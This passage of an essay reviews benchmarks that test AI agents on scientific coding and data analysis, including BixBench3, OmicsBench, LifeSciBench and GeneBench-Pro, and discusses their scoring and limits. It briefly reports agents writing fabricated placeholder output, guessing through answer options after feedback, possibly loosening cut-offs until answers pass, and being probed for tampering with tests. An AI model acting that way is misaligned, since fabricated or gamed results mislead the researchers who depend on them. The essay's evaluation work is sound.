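SciCode has 80 main problems, divided into 338 subproblems. A simulation of moving particles, for example, could be split into setting the starting positions, computing the forces, advancing the particles by one time step and measuring the energy. A model solves a main problem only if all its subproblems work. Whoever writes such a problem knows what the output should mean and can pick inputs that would expose a likely mistake, which a random-number generator can't do. But the writer has already chosen the method and ordered the steps, so the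 scores barely measure whether a model could have planned the analysis.

The usual test set has 65 of the main problems. In *POSEIDON*, the seven large models solved between 12 and 16 of them (18.5% to 24.6%). With so few problems, the difference between the best and the worst model could easily be due to chance.

Models scored much higher on subproblems than on main problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was best on both, with 59.7% on subproblems and 24.6% on main problems. Each main problem has four or five subproblems, so if successes were independent, the model would have solved only about 10% of main problems. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain problems. The main-problem score is more relevant to a researcher who needs a complete program.

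Terminal-Bench-Science also relies on scientists, who contributed 70 tasks from their own research workflows. Scores on its first leaderboard range from 3.3% to 30.0%, the latter achieved by Claude Opus 5, so it separates models better than SciCode now does.

### Repairs to whole repositories

Most scientific programming involves changing existing software. Bug fixes are unusually good material for a benchmark because someone noticed that the code was wrong and someone else corrected it. The corrected version may have other bugs, but the fix removed one that mattered to a user.

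Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-bench Science*, collected 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 fields, of which chemistry is the largest. On average the agent faces about 80,600 lines of code, while the reference repair adds 118 lines and deletes 45. There are three kinds of task:

- 52 *issue-driven* tasks start from a bug that users or developers had reported.
- 49 *expert-exploratory* tasks show the agent a scientific anomaly, such as a biased result, and leave it to find the cause.
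- 18 *engineering-integration* tasks require it to connect several modules so that a complete workflow runs.

For a reported bug, Xu and colleagues restored the code to its state just before the fix and checked that they could reproduce the failure. They then removed the project's history, which might give away the solution. The agent gets a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs and some public tests. Hidden tests run on a separate system, and only after the agent submits its repair.

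The hidden tests change the size of the data, the order of the inputs or the boundary conditions to catch repairs that only fix the visible example. In one task, the program calculates different energies for two descriptions of the same crystal, although the physical energy must be the same. The hidden tests check whether the repaired program gives matching energies in other cases too. This check doesn't require knowing the true energy, so these tests depend less on the reference solution than BioCoder's do.

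The best of eight agents, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, fully repaired fewer than half of the 119 tasks. In *SWE-bench Science*, a blog post about the benchmark, Vaughan (2026) reports that this agent's success rates were 65.31% on the exploratory tasks and 27.78% on the integration tasks, which correspond to 32 of 49 and 5 of 18. If those counts are right, the agent solved at most 22 of the 52 issue-driven tasks, or 42%.

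It's surprising that ordinary bug reports were harder than open-ended investigations. Vaughan suggests that agents are better at following an expert's lead than at diagnosing faults that cross several components. But Xu and colleagues hide the cause in the exploratory tasks, so there isn't much of a lead to follow. The exploratory tasks may instead have had easier repairs. The low integration score is also uncertain, because five successes in 18 tasks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 53%.

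Xu and colleagues tested the value of scientific guidance, such as equations, excerpts from papers and expert advice, by removing it from the 91 tasks where they could leave everything else unchanged. The guidance raised average test scores and saved tokens, but it did not reliably increase the number of complete repairs. Guidance that fit the problem poorly could keep the agent focused on the wrong idea. Similarly, relevant context in BioCoder's prompts helped, but the rest was useless or harmful. Benchmark builders should therefore treat the choice of background material as part of the task and report it with the score.

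Results are better on another repository benchmark, *ScienceIDE* (2026), which includes 85 difficult repair and implementation tasks in codebases of 10,000 to 100,000 lines, with a limit of one hour per task. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1%, Claude Opus 5 64.6% and OpenAI's Astra 63.1%. Opus 5 solved fewer than half of the tasks in the other benchmark, so neither figure should be read as a general success rate for scientific software.

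### What pass or fail leaves out

A program can pass every test and still be poor scientific software. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PETSc, a library of more than 6,000 functions for solving large systems of equations on parallel computers. Models often wrote PETSc programs that compiled, ran and gave the right answer, but handled errors with CHKERRQ, a command that PETSc's developers had declared outdated in 2022. This doesn't affect the answer today, but whoever maintains the program will have to replace the command.

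Their benchmark, PETSCAGENT-BENCH, has six problems and 14 evaluators, which are separate checks in five categories.

| Category | What the evaluators check | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Compiling, running, memory safety, numerical accuracy | 35 |
| Library-specific | Use of PETSc's functions, best practices, error handling, parallel computing | 20 |
| Performance | Running time | 15 |
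| Code | Readability, style, documentation | 15 |
| Appropriateness | Choice of algorithm and of solver | 15 |

Four of the evaluators are gates, which check that the program compiles, runs to the end, handles memory safely and calls PETSc's functions validly. A program that fails any gate gets a total score of zero. A program that passes all four gets a score between 0 and 1 from each of the other evaluators. The score for numerical accuracy, for example, is e^(−error/0.001), where the error is relative to the reference answer. An error of 0.01% scores 0.90, 0.1% scores 0.37, and 1% scores almost 0.

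Three frontier models wrote readable, well-organized code but had trouble with correctness on the harder problems and with PETSc's conventions. A single pass rate would not have shown the trouble with conventions.

However, a high total score can hide wrong numerical results. Correctness is the average of four evaluators, and any program that passes the gates has already earned full marks on three of them. By the published formula, a program whose numbers are entirely wrong loses only about a quarter of the 35 points for correctness. In principle, it could still score about 91 out of 100, while a program with the right numbers and a small memory leak would get zero. Zhang, Smith and colleagues recommend reading the category scores as well as the total, but the program with the wrong numbers would still score 75% for correctness. Numerical accuracy should also be a gate for scientific code.

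At least 30 of the 100 points also depend on an LLM judge, which is used throughout the code and appropriateness categories. Zhang, Smith and colleagues have not yet compared its judgments with those of PETSc experts, and they describe the scores as aids to expert assessment. Checking the choice of solver is worth attempting, because output tests can easily miss a poor one. But until someone compares the LLM's judgments with those of experts, the benchmark's deterministic checks deserve more trust than its LLM-judged scores.

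### What it means to beat an expert

In December 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. The article doesn't name the study or the people who ran it, so readers can't look up the tasks, the experts or the scoring.

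In the article's evaluation, each agent started from a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve or replace it, using development data. The agent won if its final program scored higher, by any margin, on hidden test cases than the expert's program for the same task. Claude won by more than five points on 72 tasks.

The score must have measured something other than agreement with the expert's output, such as prediction accuracy on new data or running time. If the hidden tests had compared each output with the expert's, as BioCoder's tests do, the expert would have had a perfect score by definition, and the agent could at best have tied. EconoTimes doesn't say what the score measured, and five points mean little if the scale is unknown. "Beat" therefore means only that the agent's program did better on an automatic measure, not that the expert's program was wrong or that the agent did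 better science.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a better-documented benchmark in computer science, works similarly, grading most of its tasks against code that researchers released with their papers. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, the benchmark's builders deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and gave agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 papers, and GPT-6 Astra on 22. Here, too, the original code only provides a score to beat, and the value of beating it depends on how well the score measures what the researchers were trying to do.

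Luck may also have affected the 100-task comparison, because each system had only one run per task. Budanaz and colleagues ran the same agent 20 times on the same kernel and found that its programs ranged from half the speed of the baseline to 100 times faster. They also cite a re-evaluation of four code-optimization benchmarks in which only 6.11% of the programs labeled as fast were significantly faster than the standard version when timed over 30 runs. Luck is unlikely to explain 86 wins out of 100, but it could well explain the five-task gap between Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol.

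## Building tasks from published studies

Published studies are another source of reference answers. A benchmark builder can give an agent the data from a study and compare the agent's results with the published ones. The builder has to decide which paper to use, what to tell the agent, which outputs to require, and how to score them.

In a task based on the airway-cell experiment, for example, the reference answer would be Love and colleagues' list of affected genes. The hardest decision is how much of the method to describe to the agent, because an agent that doesn't know the original cut-offs could reasonably choose different ones.

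### ScienceAgentBench and BixBench

ScienceAgentBench (2024) has 102 tasks from 44 papers in four fields, including bioinformatics and computational chemistry. For each task, the agent gets instructions and a dataset and must write one Python program. When the benchmark came out, the best agent solved 32.4% of the tasks with three attempts at each, and background knowledge from experts raised this only to 34.3%. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven large models, which solved between 52.9% and 64.7% of the tasks.

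The original BixBench (2025) instead asks questions that an agent can answer only by analyzing the data. The first models its builders tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered at most 17% correctly without answer choices and did no better than chance on multiple choice. On the current 205 questions, Zhang and colleagues' seven models scored 39.5% to 50.2% without answer choices and 69.3% to 77.6% on multiple choice.

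Guessing explains only part of this gap. If each question had four options, a model that could solve half the questions and picked at random on the rest would score about 63%. The options probably also help a model detect errors in its analysis, when its result isn't among them. A scientist with a new dataset has no such list, so the lower scores are more relevant.

*LifeSciBench*, a benchmark paper from OpenAI (Liu, Ho and colleagues), describes BixBench as mostly saturated. This seems inconsistent with scores of at most 50%, although faulty questions may explain some of the failures. Those questions led to a corrected subset, BixBench-Verified-50.

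### BixBench3: whole studies from raw data

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to redo the computational part of 20 published studies. The agents must produce artifacts rather than answer questions. These are files such as a table of read counts or a list of genes that differ between groups. The 20 tasks require 138 artifacts in total, and a program compares each one with the file the original authors published.

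A paper qualified if its raw data were public, its authors had published at least four usable artifacts, and the analysis could run within 24 hours on a machine with 32 processors. AI agents screened the papers and drafted the tasks. Koch and colleagues then ran some models on each task and fixed problems with the prompt, the data or the grading. Sixteen of the tasks involve measurements of gene activity. Each task has between 7 and 241 gigabytes of raw data.

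The prompt has four parts:

- General instructions describe the computer, the installed software and the rules for internet access.
- The research objective gives the biological question and describes the data.
- The method guidance names the programs, settings, comparisons and filters to use, without revealing the results.
- The required outputs fix the name, format and columns of every artifact.

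Agents can download software and reference genomes, but an LLM screens other requests and refuses any for the paper itself or its processed data.

#### A study as a dependency graph

One task comes from a study of how losing the gene *tcer-1* affects the worm *C. elegans*. The agent gets sequencing data from normal worms and two mutants, with three samples of each. Some of the data measure messenger RNA, the copies of genes that cells use to make proteins. The rest measure small RNAs, short molecules that can silence genes.

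The agent first makes a count table for each kind of RNA. It uses each table to compare the mutants with the normal worms, then lists what changed at least twofold in both mutants. Finally, it combines the two kinds of data to find genes whose small RNAs went down while their messenger RNA went up, or the reverse. These steps produce 14 artifacts, the most of any task.

Koch and colleagues represent each study as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from each artifact to those that depend on it and never form a loop. An artifact's depth is the number of analysis steps between it and the raw data. Of the 138 artifacts, 56 are at depth 1 (count tables, for example), 44 are at depth 2, and 38 are deeper. The grading program compares every artifact with the published version, so an agent that makes one mistake in a count table can lose credit for several artifacts that depend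 on it.

#### Scoring one artifact

Up to four metrics apply to an artifact, depending on what it contains. Two of them matter for a table of gene activity, such as the messenger RNA table in the worm study. The first is F1, which measures how well two sets match:

F1 = 2 × (items in both sets) / (items in the agent's set + items in the published set)

The program computes it once for the rows, which are genes, and once for the columns, which are samples. The second is Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures how well the numbers agree:

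CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the published values and the agent's values, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and s_xy is their covariance. If the agent's values were all too high by the same amount, an ordinary correlation would still be perfect, but the last term in the denominator would lower the CCC.

Suppose the published table has 20,000 genes and nine samples. The agent's table has 19,500 genes, and 19,000 of them are also in the published table, so the row F1 is 38,000/39,500, or 0.96. All nine sample names match, giving a column F1 of 1, and the CCC is 0.90. The artifact score is the product of the three, 0.87. An artifact passes if it scores at least 0.80, so this one passes.

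If the agent had misnamed one of the nine columns, the column F1 would be 16/18, or 0.89, and the artifact score would drop to 0.77. The artifact would fail even if every number in it were unchanged.

The other two metrics serve a similar purpose for other kinds of data. One compares category labels, such as each cell's type, and the other measures the overlap between stretches of the genome.

Multiplying the metrics makes the threshold stricter for artifacts scored on more of them. A table with equal scores on three metrics needs about 0.93 on each to pass, while a plain list of genes needs only a row F1 of 0.80.

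Some errors also lower the CCC more than others. The program puts some values on a logarithmic scale before computing the CCC. If the base-2 logarithms of the counts have a standard deviation of 3, doubling every count lowers a perfect CCC only to 0.95. Reversing the direction of every change in a table of differences, as could happen in the airway-cell analysis, would make the CCC negative, and the artifact would fail.

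#### Where the threshold comes from

To choose the threshold, Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 artifacts from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 meant the artifact had real discrepancies but still supported the same main interpretation as the published one. The ratings and the artifact scores had a rank correlation of 0.76, which is good evidence that the program measures something experts care about. Artifacts rated 4 or 5 scored 0.80 on average, and this became the threshold.

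An average is an odd choice for a minimum because, unless all the acceptable artifacts scored exactly 0.80, some that experts had accepted scored lower and would fail the benchmark. The score that best separated artifacts rated 4 or 5 from the rest would have been a better threshold. All 25 artifacts also came from one model, GLM 5.2, and other models may make different kinds of mistakes. The threshold is therefore a reasonable but rough guide to whether an artifact keeps its biological meaning.

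#### Results

A model's score on a task is the share of artifacts that pass, and its overall score is the average over the 20 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models, with 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.47 and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.46 each. Each model ran each task only once, so these differences mean little. Koch and colleagues published these scores in August 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

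Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.41, largely because it broke the format rules on three tasks, for example by replacing required column names with its own. Without those tasks, it would have been second with 0.455, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.458. Files with the wrong column names can break the next program in a pipeline, so some penalty is fair. But the score doesn't show whether an agent mislabeled good results or couldn't do the analysis.

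Agents scored much lower on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, averaging 0.10, compared with 0.34 on tasks with 50 to 100 gigabytes and 0.37 on smaller ones. This probably reflects the limits of 24 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory as well as the agents' skill, since large datasets leave less time to recover from a failed step.

The effect of depth was less regular, with an average of 30% of artifacts passing at depth 1, 44% at depth 2 and 24% at depth 3 or more. If errors simply accumulated, fewer artifacts would pass at depth 2 than at depth 1. Depth 2 may have the higher pass rate because many of its artifacts compare groups of samples. Wang and colleagues found that measuring genes relative to another sample reduced the influence of the software, so an agent's counts might differ from the published ones while its comparisons still agree. The artifacts at each depth also come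 from a different mix of studies.

An average attempt took 6.8 hours, 102 million tokens (the units of text that models process) and $43, so running one model once on all the tasks costs about $860. The most expensive attempt cost $525. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. Models that scored at least 0.40 averaged between 28 and 179 million tokens per task, and the others averaged between 8 and 285 million.

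#### How the agents failed

Koch and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 review every attempt and tag it with any of ten kinds of failure. Stopping early and repeating the same failing command without a new idea were each about twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as overall. Of the 65 highest-scoring attempts, one stopped early and none kept repeating a failing command.

The most worrying tag is for synthetic or placeholder output, where the agent writes made-up, empty or formula-based values instead of results from the data. This was also more common among the lowest-scoring attempts. Comparing the output with the published artifact will usually catch it in BixBench3, but new research has no such artifact, and an invented table in the right format could easily pass for a real one. Every agent must also write a methods file that discloses substitutions and skipped steps, but this helps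 only if the agent is honest.

Models with more tags had lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.92. But the judge saw each attempt's grades before choosing the tags, so the tags don't independently confirm the scores. They are still useful for finding problems to look into.

### Whether to prescribe the method

The method guidance for the worm study gives every setting for the program that trims the reads, the exact versions of the aligner and of DESeq2, and the cut-offs for counting a gene as changed. This settles in advance many of the choices on which competent analysts disagree, as the 70 brain-imaging teams did.

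Without such guidance, an agent analyzing the airway-cell data could give a defensible answer to a vague question and still fail badly. An agent that used a false discovery rate of 5% instead of 10% would report 4,070 genes and pass, with an F1 of 0.91 against the published list of 4,897. An agent that looked for genes whose activity more than doubled or halved would report 204 genes and fail, with an F1 of 0.08. Both scores assume that the shorter gene lists are contained in the longer ones.

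Koch and colleagues give the same reason for prescribing the method, and they acknowledge that a high score shows only that an agent can carry out a plan, not that it can make one. BixBench3 takes the method from the published study and mostly tests whether the agent's programs run, follow conventions and compute what the task asks for. An agent that replaced an unsuitable method with a better one would probably lose points.

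Mistakes in the papers cause a similar problem. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that "the benchmark inherits any limitations that may be present in its source papers", including the original authors' errors and incomplete descriptions of methods. Some published results are wrong because of coding errors. If a source paper's analysis had swapped two samples, an agent that kept them in the right order would get a low score.

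Nobody knows how many of the 138 artifacts contain such errors. One low-effort way to look for them would be to find artifacts on which several good models agree with each other but not with the paper. Experts could check those artifacts first, though the models' agreement wouldn't prove the paper wrong.

A builder could also prescribe only the estimand, run several suitable methods, and accept any answer within the range of their results. This would take more work, and the range might be wide enough to include wrong answers. For a benchmark with one published result per artifact, prescribing the method is better, as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of scientific judgment.

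### OmicsBench: one step at a time

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) also builds tasks from published studies, but gives the agent one step at a time. Its 97 tasks consist of 662 subtasks, and the agent keeps its files and earlier reasoning from one subtask to the next. This is closer to how many scientists work with an agent, since they ask for one analysis and look at it before asking for the next.

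Human experts choose the papers and datasets. One agent then drafts each task, and another checks that the paper supports the answers and that the prompt doesn't reveal them. Finally, human experts edit or reject the task. Shaked and Nagisetty have published only three of the tasks, to keep the answers to the other 94 out of future models' training data.

One of the published tasks concerns a rare type of human kidney cell, labeled PT_VCAM1, that makes the protein VCAM1. The first subtask is to find the 15 genes whose activity is most increased in these cells and the 15 whose activity is most decreased. Its instructions specify the filters, the cut-offs and the formula for ranking the genes. A later subtask is to identify which gene-controlling proteins become more or less active. Its instructions suggest a method but don't require one, so it needs an extra rule for choosing between related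 proteins that bind almost the same stretch of DNA. Builders need to add more rules of this kind when they leave more choices open.

The same task also shows how easily a prompt can reveal an answer. In one subtask, the agent must say whether each of four genes becomes more or less active as cells turn into PT_VCAM1 cells. One is the gene for VCAM1, so an agent could answer that part from the cells' name alone.

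#### Scores and second chances

Each subtask gets a score between 0 and 1, and a task's score is the average of its subtasks' scores. Without feedback, mean scores ranged from 0.43 for Grok 4.3 to 0.57 for Claude Opus 5. These aren't comparable with BixBench3's scores, because OmicsBench gives partial credit while BixBench3 counts only artifacts that pass. With multiple-choice subtasks excluded, only 15% to 24% of first attempts scored at least 0.7, depending on the model and the software running it.

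In a second mode, the agent learns when an answer has scored below 0.7 and gets up to three attempts in total. This raised mean scores by 0.09 to 0.13, and the highest mean was 0.67. Some of the gain may come from guessing. On a question with four options, an agent that picks at random and never repeats an answer has a 75% chance of finding the right one within three attempts. Shaked and Nagisetty saw agents work through the options like this, and warn that an agent could also loosen a cut-off until its list of genes passes. They therefore treat the gains as an upper limit on how much feedback helps.

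Every model scored lower on subtasks that built on earlier answers than on those that didn't. This is consistent with errors carrying over, but the later steps may also be harder in themselves.

The most common failures involved choosing the wrong set of results. Agents often returned every gene that passed a cut-off when the subtask asked for a short list. The task's wording may sometimes be to blame for this, because a request for a "compact" set leaves the agent to guess how many genes the paper's authors chose. In other cases, agents added their own cut-offs to the specified ones, which is clearly a failure to follow instructions. Grok 4.3 stood out for answering from memory without opening the data, which accounted for half of its failures that fit a recurring pattern.

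### Programs, rubrics and LLM judges

BixBench3 and OmicsBench score answers with programs, which give the same score every time and can check large tables. But a program can reject a correct answer because of how the agent wrote it. The gene CD274 is also known as PD-L1 and B7-H1, and an exact text comparison would accept only one of the three names. OmicsBench therefore has 58 graders, some of which look up genes, organisms and other entities in reference databases.

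Programs can't easily score a written argument, such as a criticism of someone else's method, so Liu and colleagues use rubrics. A rubric lists specific things that an answer should contain, each worth a number of points. LifeSciBench has 750 tasks and 19,020 rubric criteria, about 25 per task, written by 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

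In one task, the model reads a description of a study that used chemical marks on DNA to estimate whether liver disease speeds up aging, then reviews the analysis. It earns four points for noting that researchers had developed and validated the age formula in blood, not liver, and five for noting that the correction for batch differences didn't protect the difference between patients and healthy people. The task tests the judgment that BixBench3 leaves out.

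Rubrics can have problems too. One LifeSciBench example asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies for a patient with cervical cancer, but its rubric gives points for five possible drug targets. Each target is worth three points, plus more for statistics about it. In the published excerpt, the statistics for one target are worth six points. If the same is true of the other four, the five targets are worth 45 points in total.

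An otherwise perfect answer that discussed only the two targets behind the rubric's preferred drugs would then score 73 and narrowly pass. An answer that discussed and recommended only one of them, as the prompt allows, would score 53 and fail. Liu and colleagues had reviewers check that questions and rubrics matched, but the reviewers seem to have missed this mismatch.

The best of five models, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), the model passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or web links. It did worst on tasks that required a number, passing 14.8%. OpenAI suggests that stricter grading may explain some of this, because a small calculation error can make an answer fail when it must be exact.

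A grader still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. When there are thousands of answers, the grader is usually an LLM judge, meaning an LLM that scores another model's output. LLM judges can also work without a detailed rubric, for example by comparing a free-form answer with a reference answer. Scores from any method should match what experts would give, but there is little evidence on whether they do.

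| Scoring method | Example | Evidence of agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Program | BixBench3's artifact scores | Correlation of 0.76 with expert ratings of 25 artifacts from one model |
| Rubric with automated grading | LifeSciBench | Experts regraded a sample of answers, but Liu and colleagues published no agreement figures |
| LLM judge | OmicsBench's labels for kinds of failure | None; two runs of the same judge agreed with a kappa of 0.76 |

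The two figures of 0.76 measure different things. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible. Shaked and Nagisetty's kappa compares the judge with itself, so it shows that the labels are fairly repeatable. It doesn't show that they are correct, because a judge that made the same mistakes every time would have a perfect kappa.

LifeSciBench also had 453 outside experts review its tasks, and 96.6% agreed that they were useful for evaluation. But the experts were judging the tasks, so their agreement is little evidence that the automated grader applies the rubrics correctly. Expert opinion is also an imperfect standard, since Gould and colleagues' reviewers barely agreed with one another about the same analyses.

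On this evidence, it is best to grade tables, lists and numbers with programs, and interpretation and criticism with rubrics. Anyone who uses an LLM judge should have experts grade a sample of the same answers, drawn from several models, and publish how often the judge and the experts disagree.

### Tasks from researchers' own work

Tasks that scientists contribute from their own research, like those in Terminal-Bench-Science, don't have to depend on a published result. The benchmark's organizers received 920 proposals, approved 464 and accepted 70 finished tasks. Nineteen of these are in the life sciences, including eight in biology.

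Each task has its own tests, which vary widely. In one task, the agent follows experts' written instructions to sort 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. In another, it must prove a mathematical theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the task's builder doesn't need a reference answer.

Before accepting a task, reviewers check its scientific content and its tests separately. They also run agents on it, including one that tries to cheat, according to *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. The agent works in a separate environment from the one where its work is graded, which makes it harder to tamper with the tests.

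Claude Opus 5 had the best initial score, 30.0%. The score was low partly because reviewers rejected tasks that current systems solved easily. They used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to set the difficulty.

Scores have since more than doubled. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 40.0%, all released in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.4% of its attempts at mathematical tasks but 59.6% of those in the life sciences. The life sciences figure has a margin of error of about 6.5 points because it comes from only 19 tasks, with three attempts at each.

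A gain this large within weeks suggests that BixBench3's top score of 0.48 may also be out of date. The organizers of Terminal-Bench-Science plan to add tasks and retire those that agents have mastered, so a lower score on a later version won't necessarily mean agents have got worse.

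## Building tasks whose answers are known independently

A published result is one team's conclusion, so a benchmark built on it can repeat that team's mistakes. Benchmark builders can avoid this by using answers that nobody had to work out from the data. They can simulate the data and choose the answer in advance, or they can ask about a fact researchers recorded when making a real sample, such as which gene they had switched off. They can also use samples that several technologies have already measured independently.

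### A simulated batch effect

Suppose a builder simulates an experiment with 40 treated samples and 40 controls, in which the treatment raises a gene's activity by 1.0. The samples went through the laboratory in two batches, and every measurement in batch B is 2.0 too high. Batch B contains 30 of the treated samples but only 10 of the controls. The agent gets the measurements with their treatment and batch labels, and must estimate the treatment's effect.

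Set the untreated level in batch A to 0 and ignore random noise for now. The treated samples average 1.0 + 2.0 × 30/40 = 2.5, and the controls average 2.0 × 10/40 = 0.5. The naive difference is therefore 2.0, twice the true effect. Comparing treated samples with controls within each batch gives 1.0 in both batches. If the grader accepts anything within 0.2 of 1.0, the adjusted analysis passes and the naive one fails.

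The builder should also work out what other analyses would give.

| Analysis | Estimated effect | Result with a tolerance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare within each batch, then average | 1.0 | Pass |
| Ignore the batches | 2.0 | Fail |
| Subtract each batch's average from its samples, then compare | 0.75 | Fail, by 0.05 |
| Throw away batch B | 1.0 | Pass |

An agent could easily make the mistake in the third analysis. Batch B's average is high partly because most of its samples were treated, so subtracting that average also removes some of the treatment effect. With a little random noise, the wrong answer of 0.75 would often pass. The builder could fix this by putting 36 treated samples and only four controls in batch B, which would move that answer to 0.36 and the naive one to 2.6. Discarding batch B wastes data but is valid, so the builder has to decide whether an analysis that does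 so should pass.

#### Which number to grade against

Real measurements are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, the within-batch estimate has a standard error of about 0.26. A grader that accepted only answers from 0.8 to 1.2 would reject the correct analysis on about 44% of simulated datasets. Reducing the rejection rate to 5% would take more than 500 samples instead of 80.

It's better to grade against the estimate that the correct analysis gives on the data the agent receives. If the true effect is 1.0 but that estimate is 1.3, the accepted range becomes 1.1 to 1.5. The agent can't tell from the files that the true effect is 1.0, so it could only answer 1.0 by luck or by using a different analysis.

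This again requires a reference solution, which may contain a bug. With simulated data, unlike real data, the builder can test the solution by generating thousands of datasets, running it on each, and checking whether its estimates average 1.0. Estimates from code that ignored the batches would average 2.0.

The tolerance also has to cover reasonable differences in method. Suppose the difference is 1.1 in batch A and 1.5 in batch B. A plain average gives 1.3, weighting the batches by their treated samples gives 1.4, and weighting them by their controls gives 1.2, so all three pass. But if the true effects differ, at 0.5 in batch A and 1.5 in batch B, the same three methods give 1.0, 1.25 and 0.75. These are different quantities (the 1.25 is the average effect among the treated samples), so the prompt would have to specify which one to estimate.

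### GeneBench-Pro

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes a benchmark from OpenAI that applies this approach to 129 problems in genetics and neighboring fields. Li and Ho started from the 103 problems in an earlier version, GeneBench, dropped three, redesigned 54 and added 29 new ones.

Each GeneBench-Pro problem gives the agent a short description, messy data files and a quantity to estimate, but no method. BixBench3 prompts, by contrast, name the programs and settings to use. A GeneBench-Pro problem has between 3 and 13 decision points, with a median of 6, where a plausible but wrong choice leads to a different answer.

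Li and Ho simulate all the data because they think long tasks built on historical datasets fail too many good analyses. Suppose that at each of six steps there's a 10% chance that an agent makes a defensible choice the builder hadn't thought of, and that any such choice changes the answer. Then even an agent that never made a mistake would pass only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. With 13 steps it would pass 25% of the time. The benchmark would look difficult partly because the grading rejected defensible answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) adds the opposite danger, that an agent can make basic errors and still pass if the task is too insensitive to them.

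Four of the design rules matter most for the reference answers:

- *Recoverable target.* The grader uses the estimate that the correct analysis gives on the agent's files, as in the batch example, and not the value that went into the simulation.
- *Single defensible answer.* If several approaches look reasonable at first, something in the data or the prompt must rule out all but one.
- *Numerical separation.* Plausible wrong analyses must miss the accepted range by a clear margin.
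- *Robust quality control.* Where the agent has to remove bad data, any sensible cut-off must lead to the same result.

Li and Ho check the separation with ablation tests, rerunning the analysis with plausible wrong decisions at different stages to see what answers result. The table for the batch example is a small ablation test. They also run frontier models on each draft and read the records, looking for leaked answers and unintended ways to reach the right number. The failures should be spread over several decision points, because if every agent fails at the same one, the problem tests only that step.

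An agent passes only if every graded number is within its tolerance. The prompts tell agents that the data come from a real experiment and that the quality of their reasoning will count, but the data are simulated and the written reasoning isn't graded. Li and Ho presumably want agents to treat the problem like real work, but a model that recognizes the data as simulated may not do so.

#### What outside reviewers found

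A reference answer can be wrong even when we know how the data arose. Eleven outside experts, from graduate students to professors, reviewed 84 candidate problems and found several kinds of error. The benchmark includes 82 of those problems.

One problem asked for the genetic correlation between two traits, which measures how far the same genetic variants influence both. The reference code was supposed to use LD score regression, a standard method, but the reviewer found that it used the wrong number of variants and weighted all data points equally, while the method uses different weights. An agent that applied the method properly could have failed. In a second problem, another reviewer found that a faulty formula in the simulation made children too genetically unlike their parents. In a third, the grader rejected a legitimate way of allowing for uncertainty about which ancestors a stretch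 of DNA came from.

Li and Ho corrected these problems, but 47 of the 129 had no outside review and probably contain some similar mistakes. Such mistakes would usually lower the pass rate, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, passed 34.1% of the time on unreviewed problems and 25.7% on reviewed ones. This is only weak evidence that the unreviewed problems are no worse, because Li and Ho didn't choose the problems for review at random.

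### One problem in detail

The paper works through a problem about DRX1, an invented disease gene. A child gets the disease only by inheriting a faulty copy from each parent, so if both parents are carriers, with one faulty copy each, the risk is 1 in 4 for each conception. The agent must estimate the risk for a couple in which one person has African ancestry and a negative carrier test, and the other is picked at random from a list of possible partners.

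A negative test doesn't remove the risk, because the test misses some carriers. If q is the share of carriers in the population, s is the share of carriers that the test detects, and false alarms are negligible, then the chance that someone with a negative result is still a carrier is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

With made-up values of q = 10% and s = 70%, this is 3.2%. An agent that overestimated s as 90% would get 1.1%, about a third of the right answer.

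The data come in five tables, and the analysis has three stages:

1. *Deciding who is a carrier.* One kind of faulty copy is a deletion, and the agent must distinguish it from a duplicated stretch of DNA that produces a similar signal. Some people also have two markers on the same copy of the gene, which count as one faulty copy.
2. *Estimating how well the test works.* The agent does this from control samples whose status is known. The test is bad at detecting the deletion in people of African ancestry, so a single average over all controls makes a negative result look more reassuring than it is.
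3. *Combining the risks.* The partner's chance of being a carrier has to be an average over the whole list. Only some of the partners had a test, and they aren't typical of the rest.

The reference answers are 0.0396 for the remaining carrier risk and 0.00277 for the couple's risk. The couple's risk is ¼ × 0.0396 × the partner's chance of being a carrier, so that chance must be about 28%. An agent that did the first two stages perfectly but then averaged over the tested partners would get the couple's risk wrong and fail the problem.

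### Scores, and the gap between noticing and acting

Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, and the Pro and Claude models five times. The table gives the average pass rate at each model's best setting.

| Model | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
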